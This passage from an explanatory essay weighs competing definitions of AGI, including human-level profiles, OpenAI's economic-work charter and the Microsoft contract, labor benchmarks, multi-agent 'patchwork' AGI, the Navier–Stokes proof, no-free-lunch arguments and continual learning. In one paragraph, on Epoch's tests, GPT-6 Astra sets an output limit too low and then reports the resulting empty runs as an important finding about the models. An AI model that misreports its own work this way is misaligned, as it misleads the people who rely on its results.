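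### Which human?

"Human-level" sounds like a single standard, but people differ enormously, and the definitions compare machines with different people.

| Definition | Whom it compares with | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Adults who have the skill in question | The median, on most tasks |
| The ten-faculty profile (Burnell and colleagues) | Adults with at least a secondary education | No fixed threshold for AGI |
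| The AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Full marks in all ten domains |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Most people | No failures that months of searching can find |

These standards are also stricter than they sound, because they apply to many abilities at once. A system exactly at the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties would have no ability below the median, which is true of very few people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. In reality they tend to go together, but even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would be. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their 100% describes someone who has mastered every tested area, not a typical college graduate.

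So most people would fail these tests for AGI. That isn't necessarily a flaw in the definitions, because they are meant to describe the range of human cognition, and no individual has all of it. A defender can also reply that a vague standard is still useful when a system is far from meeting it, as GPT-4 was. The vagueness matters more as systems approach the human range, because a system can then meet one definition in the table but not another. Some researchers also doubt that human intelligence is general enough to serve as the model.

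### Do human tests work on machines?

Psychologists ask people to repeat lists of digits to learn about a wider ability, since people who can hold a long list in mind also tend to be better at following a complicated argument. A language model can repeat the list because the digits are still in its input. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, but we can't assume that this score predicts what it would in a person.

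Krakauer also points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many someone has. He therefore treated AI models like people taking an IQ test. Among 19 models on five common benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, much more than the corresponding factor, g, does in people. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models specialized in step-by-step reasoning appeared. The last group had only four models, so the decline is tentative. If it is real, models were becoming better overall but less general in the psychologists' sense.

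Krakauer also explains why such correlations may mean something different in machines. People who take an IQ test are a sample from a natural population. But AI models come out one after another and learn from much of the same text, and their developers try to raise their scores on known benchmarks. A strong common factor in their scores could mean only that newer models are better at everything.

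Defenders have some good replies. Hendrycks and colleagues test each narrow ability directly, so they don't have to assume that one good result implies another. Their definition also specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can rephrase or replace a question if they suspect a model has seen it before. Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of test for each faculty and an estimate of the uncertainty in every result.

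These precautions make it harder to pass by memorizing answers, but they don't show that a machine with a perfect profile can do the many human tasks that no one tested. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, one researcher says the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Legg's open-ended search is a partial answer, since it looks directly for failures that the tests missed.

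### Physical and social skills

Melanie Mitchell objects that definitions of this kind leave out physical and social skills. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors or motors. This is reasonable up to a point. A physicist who becomes paralyzed is no less intelligent, so a lack of hands alone shouldn't disqualify a computer.

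But much of what makes physical work difficult happens in the brain. Someone folding a shirt has to predict how the cloth will move and correct each motion as it goes wrong. A language model given a perfect pair of hands would not automatically be able to use them. Leaving out physical skill therefore leaves out some thinking too. Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or robot under generation, but they don't cover touch in detail.

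Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their test already covers social skills. It includes knowledge of how people feel under common sense, recognizing facial expressions under vision, and questions about what other people believe under reasoning. In one example, Mary picks up a closed can of chips in a shop, and the system has to say whether she knows that the chips are moldy. The questions about beliefs are worth 2 points out of 100, and GPT-5 got both.

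Answering a question about a customer is easier than dealing with her when she comes back angry and wants a refund. Over a whole conversation, a person has to notice her mood, choose what to say and try something else if it doesn't work. Burnell and colleagues come closer to covering this ability by treating social cognition, which includes responding appropriately to other people, as a separate faculty. They also found that it is one of the areas that lack good tests.

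## AGI as the ability to do people's work, with one system or many

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition judges systems by the work they can do across the whole economy. A shop owner could judge a machine for dealing with angry customers in the same way. She could let it handle some refunds and see how it does, without needing to test its social cognition.

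This definition doesn't mention learning, memory or reasoning, and it uses the plural "systems". A single model that did most jobs better than people would qualify, but so would a thousand programs that each did one job. OpenAI has changed the wording at times but kept the plural. *The OpenAI Mission*, by co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, refers to "automated systems", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The second wording sets a different standard because it compares intelligence instead of work.

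The words "highly autonomous" exclude tools. An AI assistant that lets one accountant do the work of ten may put the other nine out of a job, but it isn't AGI in the charter's sense as long as the remaining accountant has to direct it.

### Nilsson's employment test

The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) still lists the employment test among the main proposed tests.

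Nilsson wanted researchers to pass his test with general-purpose systems rather than a separate program for every job. These systems would have a few basic abilities, and people could then teach them as they would teach a new employee. But his test only counts the jobs that machines can do, so a huge collection of special-purpose programs would pass it too.

The main argument for defining AGI this way is that the definition tracks the consequences people care about. A government planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs machines can do, and it matters much less whether they do them with one network or five hundred. The definition also avoids some of the trouble with cognitive profiles, where somebody has to decide whether speed should count as much as reasoning. Here, prices supply the weights, and customers and employers already judge the results. But the definition gives no weight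 to unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

### How much is "most"?

People can still disagree about how to weight different jobs. Imagine an economy with 60 warehouse workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $100,000. If machines outperform all the programmers and none of the warehouse workers, they can do most of the work if jobs are weighted by wages (69%), but not if every job counts equally (40%).

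Physical work makes a similar difference. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of all working hours. If those tasks also account for three-quarters of the hours spent on physical tasks, then physical tasks take up about 45% of working time. Software that did everything else better than people would then cover about 55%, which is only just "most".

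The charter doesn't settle whether a system must compete with people on cost to "outperform" them. A robot that folds shirts perfectly for $200 an hour may do better work than people, but it is too expensive for a laundry to use. The same research shows how much cost matters. Robots or language models have at least some ability to do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time, but robots can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, Anthropic expects that share to take 40 years to reach 10%.

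The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. Observatories and insurance companies once employed people to do arithmetic by hand, but machines now do it so cheaply that it has almost disappeared from the list of human jobs. If this keeps happening, the remaining paid work will mostly be whatever people still do, and machines will never seem to have reached the threshold. The charter could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs at some date, such as 2018, but it doesn't.

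### AGI in a contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received the right to sell some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) followed this provision through its later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

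The charter's definition was too vague for a contract of this size. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A sum of money is easier to check than a share of all valuable work, but it is a poor measure of how much of that work a system can do. Apple makes roughly that much in a year, largely by selling phones, so a company could reach the sum without AGI. And if several companies had machines that could do most jobs, competition might push prices so low that none made much profit.

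In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights also became less dependent on AGI. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, though its exclusive rights still lasted only until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

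OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause on April 27, 2026, so the panel never had to make a ruling. Under the present agreement, Microsoft has a non-exclusive license through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for the new terms was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, a rival of Microsoft. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects the remark to the charter's definition, but it had no effect on the payments.

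### Testing AI on paid work

Nobody has measured what share of all work AI can do better than people, but several research groups have tested AI on samples of work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200. The AI gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

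When the test came out in late 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but its ring still had crude prongs. GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed.

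The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but it accepted such work far too often. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of task the AI workers are bad at.

Even a perfect score would fall well short of the charter's standard, because the projects involve no physical labor and no direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in this and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance architect also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with them when they change their minds.

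The research organization Epoch AI gave AI models its own staff's regular tasks, to test them on something closer to a whole job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that a human employee would have to meet. But a human employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise every task, so the score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work.

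For example, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who didn't check the setup would have drawn a false conclusion, so any estimate of the time Astra saved on the experiment has to subtract the time someone spends checking it.

The researchers also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing solved tasks makes a test more useful for comparing new models, but it also makes AI look further from doing the whole job. The example of the human calculators shows the same problem on a larger scale.

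In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test models in fields where they expect the best AI to earn the most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They reject the goal of representing the whole economy and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch in November. Choosing fields this way seems sensible for tracking the newest models, but the charter's definition also covers insurance work.

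### Many services or one system

If AGI only has to do people's work, a collection of specialized systems might be the easiest way to achieve it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, developed this idea in 2019 under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that very advanced capabilities would more likely come from many services, each limited to its own kind of task, than from one all-purpose agent. One service might translate documents and another design circuits.

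Drexler argued that such a collection need not fail at a task for which it has no service, because one of its services is developing new ones. When a new kind of task comes up, the collection trains or assembles something to do it. The generality is then in the process that makes the specialists, as it was with AlphaZero.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents that communicate with each other. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that a network of agents may reach general intelligence before any single agent does. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could write alone. The first agent takes the assignment and divides it up, the second searches for company filings and news, the third extracts the revenue and income figures, and the fourth writes code to analyze the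 trends. The first agent then combines the results.

Their economic argument is stronger than this example, since a single leading model can now search, read filings and write code. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper ones wherever those are good enough. Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests a day, of which 900 are easy. A large model costs $1 per request, and a small one that handles the easy requests equally well costs 5 cents. Sending everything to the large model costs $1,000, while dividing the requests correctly costs $145. This incentive to use several models remains however good the large model gets. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

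On this view, AGI might have no clear arrival date. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. They suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. A new program for assigning tasks could suddenly make such a network much more capable, even if its agents had not changed. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring for AGI in both single agents and networks.

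But someone or something has to divide the work, and this can be the hardest part. Suppose the filings in the financial example contain a footnote explaining that the company has changed how it counts revenue. The third agent's job is to extract the figures, so it passes them on without the footnote. The fourth finds a 30% jump in revenue and concludes that sales are growing fast. The report is wrong even though each agent did its job correctly. A single system that had read the footnote could have used it when analyzing the trend.

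The agents could avoid this by passing on everything they read, but then each would need to understand all of it, and there would be less reason to have specialists. The first agent could also ask better questions, but it would have to know that accounting rules can distort a trend, so it would need a good deal of the others' expertise. Even sorting requests into easy and hard requires judging how hard a problem is before solving it. If the dispatcher has to understand every field well enough to divide the work, much of the collection's general intelligence may be in the dispatcher.

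A single capable model also needs fewer custom links to other software. Franzen reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to use browsers, spreadsheets and other programs roughly as a person does, so developers don't have to build a link to each one. Adding agents to a team can also make it perform worse. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents won a cooperative video game less often as they grew from two members to four, though this is a company's press release about one game.

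There will probably be many agents in any case, because, as *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out, every agent is limited by its own data, tools and permissions. A hospital's agent can't open a patient's bank records itself, so it has to deal with the bank's agent. But this doesn't make either agent a specialist, just as two lawyers at different firms are both generally intelligent even though they have access to different files.

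### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced the solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how several models and many people contributed.

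| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problems and giving different versions to different groups of agents | OpenAI's staff |
| Solving a related problem about fluids without friction | Nearly 100 agents, in about 50 hours |
| Moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showing them that solution | OpenAI's staff |
| Collecting the most useful ideas from each group and passing them on | OpenAI's staff, using its coding agent Codex |
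| Finding the proof | A group of about 10,000 agents, some 88 hours after the first agents started |
| Rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step | GPT-6 Astra, in 17 hours |

The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than Astra. Partway through, the staff replaced it with a version that had more training.

The thousands of agents in this case were copies of one model with different instructions, rather than specialists with complementary skills. That makes them a doubtful example of patchwork AGI, even though they exchanged 2.7 million messages and solved a problem that had defeated everyone. It is also unclear whether they could do anything together that one copy could not have done with enough time. They produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would take a single copy about 41 years at an assumed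 100 tokens per second. The large team may have mattered mainly because it was faster, though trying many approaches at once and comparing them could also have helped.

The work of the two models was more clearly divided, but even this is weak evidence for the patchwork view. Astra's part shows that it can turn a very difficult proof into a form a computer can check. It doesn't show that the stronger model couldn't have done the same, or that Astra could have found the proof. The AGI Society makes this point about the claims that Astra is AGI, saying that abilities several systems have shown between them don't necessarily belong to any one system.

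Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that relies on people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it sets the objectives itself and gives people only narrow jobs. Here, the staff instead chose the goal, decided which problem looked most promising and moved the agents accordingly. Once they had a problem to work on, the agents found the mathematics on their own, though both they and a competing team relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That reliance doesn't count against the agents, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but the staff's decisions during the run are a reason not to call the whole arrangement highly autonomous.

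### Where the system ends

Credit for solving the Navier–Stokes problem could go to the internal model, the group of agents, or all of OpenAI's models and the people who directed them, depending on what counts as the system. Ordinary test scores have the same ambiguity, as the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index comes from two agents, one that does the work and one that criticizes it as a demanding client would. They had access to more than 30 professional programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score for Claude Fable 5.1 on a test of medical work that is partly the work of Claude Opus 5, which the testers used whenever Anthropic's service refused a request.

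Under the charter's definition, it seems fair to count a system's tools and any other models it consults as part of the system. An employer who hires an accountant doesn't mind that she uses a spreadsheet or asks a colleague about tax law. One-brain generality is stricter, since it requires a single trained model. A product that passes each request to one of twenty specialist models doesn't have it, even if users never notice the switching.

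If we draw the boundary of a system widely, we can easily include people and mistake their work for the machine's. One way to check is to give the collection an unfamiliar kind of task and see whether a person has to step in. The generality belongs to the collection if it finds or trains a suitable service by itself, as Drexler imagined. If an engineer has to write a new program and connect it to the rest, some of the generality belongs to the engineer, as it did with Deep Blue. Some forecasting questions require a single unified system, which avoids this problem. OpenAI's charter doesn't, so a collection of narrow models could be AGI by its definition.

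## The case against generality as a goal

If a collection of narrow systems could do most paid work, it isn't obvious why anyone should want a general one. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality and build specialized systems instead, such as one for predicting how proteins fold and another for folding laundry.

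Critics of generality as a goal argue that human intelligence isn't general, so "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches it. They also argue that specialists do better than generalists, so generality is the wrong aim. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was until recently Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that by AGI people mean human-level AI, and that they wrongly assume human intelligence is general. He argues that evolution shaped it for survival, which is why a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. In his view, people seem general to themselves because they only notice problems they can think about. But "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine", he said in a podcast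 quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025).

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) repeats LeCun's best example, a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If someone cut these fibers in an infant and inserted a device that scrambled the signals, always in the same way, the brain would still receive all the information, but signals from neighboring points in a scene would no longer arrive side by side. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on the original arrangement. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn equally well with or without the scrambling.

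Goldfeder and colleagues' own example is weaker. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good only by human standards. But this shows a limit on his skill, not on the range of things he can learn. A system that can do every easy task and no hard ones is completely general on Hernández-Orallo's measure. Yampolskiy gives better examples of gaps in what people can learn. Software can estimate someone's age from a retinal image or work out a password from the sound of typing, and he doubts that any unaided person could learn to do either.

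Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis calls the brain general because, like a computer, it could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their objection seems right, since by Hassabis's reasoning an old laptop would also be generally intelligent. Hassabis also argues that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering, which is harder to dismiss.

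### No free lunch

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, these show that no learner does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds, none of them tasty, and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. The table shows how many correct predictions three learners would make for each of the four possible outcomes.

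| The truth about the two untried bowls | Learner 1 predicts that neither is tasty | Learner 2 predicts that both are | Learner 3 predicts that only the second is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second is | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Each learner averages one correct prediction out of two, the same as flipping a coin. No method can do better, because any pair of predictions is completely right in one row, half right in two and completely wrong in one.

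This result depends on treating all four rows as equally likely, which means assuming that the bowls you have tried tell you nothing about the others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, on the same assumption, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies. If the first row instead has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, Learner 1 gets 80% of its predictions right on average, Learner 3 gets 50% and Learner 2 gets 20%.

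Real problems do seem to be uneven in this way. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to that structure. If so, a single learner could be good at most problems that come up, even though it would do no better than chance on average across all conceivable ones.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the uniform average as a tool for showing that a learner's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is given. Wolpert never claimed that all problems are equally likely, but he warns that it isn't enough to say that some are more likely than others in the real world. If the last row of the table had the 70%, for example, Learner 2 would win. Anyone who believes in a general learner therefore needs evidence that it fits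 the real world, and the best evidence is probably its record on new tasks.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that a weaker result holds without the uniform average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This rules out AGI as Yampolskiy defines it, a system that can learn anything that any other system can. He suggests that an AI could escape the theorems by choosing among many algorithms, but Wolpert argues that a rule for choosing algorithms is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorems still apply. In the uniform average, picking the method that did best on held-out data works no better than picking the one that did worst.

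But few researchers define AGI so broadly. Chollet limits the range of tasks to those people can learn, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, so the theorems don't count against either approach.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms need a set of assumptions about the problem, M, as well as the data, D, so that training becomes w = A(D, M). The same algorithm A can then suit very different problems, as long as someone supplies the right M for each. AlphaZero's designers did something like this when they gave it the rules and board layout of each game. The more of M people have to supply, the less of the generality comes from the machine.

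### Specialists and fast learners

Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument for specialists is that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. Even when the list of tasks is finite, training a network on one task can make it worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made dramatic progress because its designers built and trained it for that one purpose.

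Gato's results partly support the case against generality, since it played Atari worse than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. But the argument from energy assumes that every task needs its own share of the learning, whereas Gato's earlier training helped it learn a new block-stacking task far better. A specialist is probably the best choice if you know the task in advance and have plenty of data, but otherwise you may need a system already trained on something relevant.

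Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a single model could match the specialists if it develops specialized parts internally. This makes their claim hard to test, because they could explain any successful general model as a collection of specialized parts.

They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. It doesn't need to have all of these skills at once, but it should learn new ones quickly. This is close to Chollet's view, except that they reject measuring progress against people.

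They say that a good definition must describe something possible, use the word "general" consistently and allow researchers to measure progress. They argue that universal intelligence is impossible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. This is a little unfair, because Legg and Hutter offer a scale and don't require a perfect score. They also argue that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition uses "general" inconsistently because it treats a well-educated adult as general, and that OpenAI's charter doesn't allow researchers to measure progress because evaluators would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

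SAI has some of the same problems. "Any task humans can do" is also an endless list, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. That choice can change which system counts as faster. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and welding in nine, while another needs four hours for each. The second system is faster on average if the two skills count equally (four hours against five), but the first is faster if bookkeeping counts three times as much (three hours against four).

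Developers can also make a system learn faster by using more hardware. AlphaZero learned chess within hours only because DeepMind used thousands of chips. Goldfeder and colleagues say the comparison should assume realistic limits on resources, but they don't specify those limits.

SAI is a more ambitious goal than most versions of AGI, since a system that achieved it could learn to beat people at everything they do. It differs mainly in allowing a separate specialist model for each task, as long as new ones can be produced quickly. In effect, SAI still requires a general learning algorithm, but the trained models can be narrow.

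### General at which tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the claim that a system is general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the possible tasks, how often each comes up, how to score the results and what resources the system may use. His own definition sets nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness.

A simplified version with only the condition of breadth shows why the mix of tasks matters. Suppose a system counts as general if it succeeds at at least 90% of the tasks it gets, and one model can do every desk task but no physical ones. The model is general in an office where 5% of the tasks are physical, since it succeeds at the other 95%, but not in a hotel where 40% are physical. Majumdar's formal proof compares two even simpler worlds, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does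 badly. The proof assumes that the system does better at some tasks than at others, which is true of every real system.

This result applies to every definition of AGI that counts or averages successes. Most of these definitions already specify a mix of tasks, but none specifies it completely.

| Definition | What decides how much each task counts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | The simplicity of the environment | The choice of programming language |
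| Chollet's measure | The value of tasks that people can do | Who sets the values |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Ten domains with equal weight | Why they should be equal |
| OpenAI's charter | Economic value | Which year's economy, and whether to count wages or jobs |
| SAI | Usefulness | What counts as useful |

Majumdar also shows that if a definition demands success under every possible mix of tasks, a system can guarantee only its score on its worst task, because one possible mix contains nothing else. This is the weakest-link rule again, under which a deaf adult would hardly count as intelligent.

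Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, but his proof doesn't show this. The proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 10% in the example. The office model would stop counting as an AGI after a change of just over 5%, because it already fails at 5% of its tasks. A tiny change would matter only for a system already on the borderline, as with any pass mark.

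He also argues that no program could reliably decide whether any given agent is an AGI. This argument relies on Rice's theorem, which is about programs that may run forever. But his agents have fixed budgets, so an evaluator could in principle run an agent on every task in a finite list. The argument therefore doesn't undermine definitions that rely on a finite set of tests.

The relativity result seems correct, but it doesn't make generality meaningless. Whether a watch is waterproof also depends on how deep you take it and for how long, so manufacturers state a depth. Some comparisons also come out the same for almost any reasonable mix of tasks, so you don't need to specify a mix to know that GPT-6 Astra is more general than Deep Blue.

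### A difference that needs a name

The best reply to LeCun is that people can learn far more than other animals, whatever we call this ability. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale, while neither animal can do what the other does. Our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so they can't have evolved a specific instinct for building submarines. On this view, generality comes in degrees, and we can judge it by how much something can learn. The website concedes that nobody has a mature theory of what makes one mind more general than another.

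Goldfeder and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that people can quickly learn a wide range of remarkable things, but they call this adaptability. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in all domains, which is what many people mean by AGI. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes this apparent contradiction and suggests that a reasonable version of his complaint would be purely about terminology. LeCun similarly told Manyika that his disagreement was with the word "general".

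*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human expertise is narrow and brittle, and that a surgeon or chess master relies on a huge store of specialized knowledge. It still concludes that a system with millions of specialized modules would be a general intelligence, because a stricter standard would also exclude most human achievement.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) accepts that general intelligence exists but questions whether it is valuable, since the longest-surviving lineages on Earth do without it and only a generally intelligent species creates threats to its own existence. This is a good reason for caution but weak evidence against the usefulness of AGI, because people mostly want AGI for what it could do, not for how long it would survive.

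The term's vagueness is a more practical problem. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was more useful when AGI was still far off, because listeners understood roughly what it meant and the exact definition hardly mattered.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a vague boundary becomes a problem only when you are close to it, and that the vagueness doesn't make the destination unreal. For example, you can walk toward a forest from five miles away without knowing which tree is the first. At the edge, two people may disagree about whether they have entered the forest, but both would agree that it exists.

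OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft followed this pattern. The companies could leave AGI vague in 2019 but later needed a more precise test. Irving's argument justifies keeping AGI as a rough goal, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system has reached it.

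## Must AGI keep learning after it has been trained?

A language model's weights usually don't change while a customer uses it, even over six months. Those fixed weights can hold a great deal of skill. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4, the best agent in early 2024, completed 43% of a set of 690 office tasks, and that Claude Fable 5 completed 98% by June 2026.

People who look for generality in the learning algorithm and people who look for it in the trained system disagree most sharply about a model that stops learning after training. In the notation w = A(D), the developers run the learning algorithm A on the data D, keep the trained model w, and stop running A. If w covers enough tasks, those who look for generality in the trained system can call it an AGI. Those who look for it in the learning algorithm will say that the general part, A, stopped running before the model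 started work.

The model lacks continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge and skills after initial training. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes, users notice this when they explain something to a model in one conversation and, by default, it has no memory of it in the next.

### The case against frozen models

In TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, Ben Goertzel says a real AGI would constantly learn new things, whether or not anyone was using it. By that standard, GPT-5 Pro falls short because its weights stopped changing when OpenAI released it. Goertzel doesn't expect larger versions of current models to fix this.

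In September 2026 he told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. That complaint probably applies more to Astra than to frozen models in general, since the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did what no person had managed. The complaint about learning is harder to answer with a better model, because even a very capable model that retains nothing new will eventually rely on outdated information, much as an accountant who remembers nothing since last spring will eventually apply a tax rule that no longer exists.

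Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raised a different objection in the same article: a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet. He said it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would learn and reason much better. This is close to Chollet's view, and is more about how efficiently a system learns than about whether its weights are frozen. A model that never stopped learning but needed a thousand examples for every lesson would still fail Bach's standard.

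In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, is most concerned that a model has no good way to update its knowledge when it fails. He says he wouldn't call a model AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

But people can lose much of their ability to learn and remain intelligent. Some patients with damage to the hippocampus can't form new lasting memories of facts or events, yet they can still hold a conversation and solve problems. It would be odd to say they no longer have general intelligence, though most of them would find it hard to learn a new job. So frozen weights seem a more serious problem for definitions of AGI based on work than for those based on reasoning, unless the system can adapt in some other way.

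### A new employee's first month

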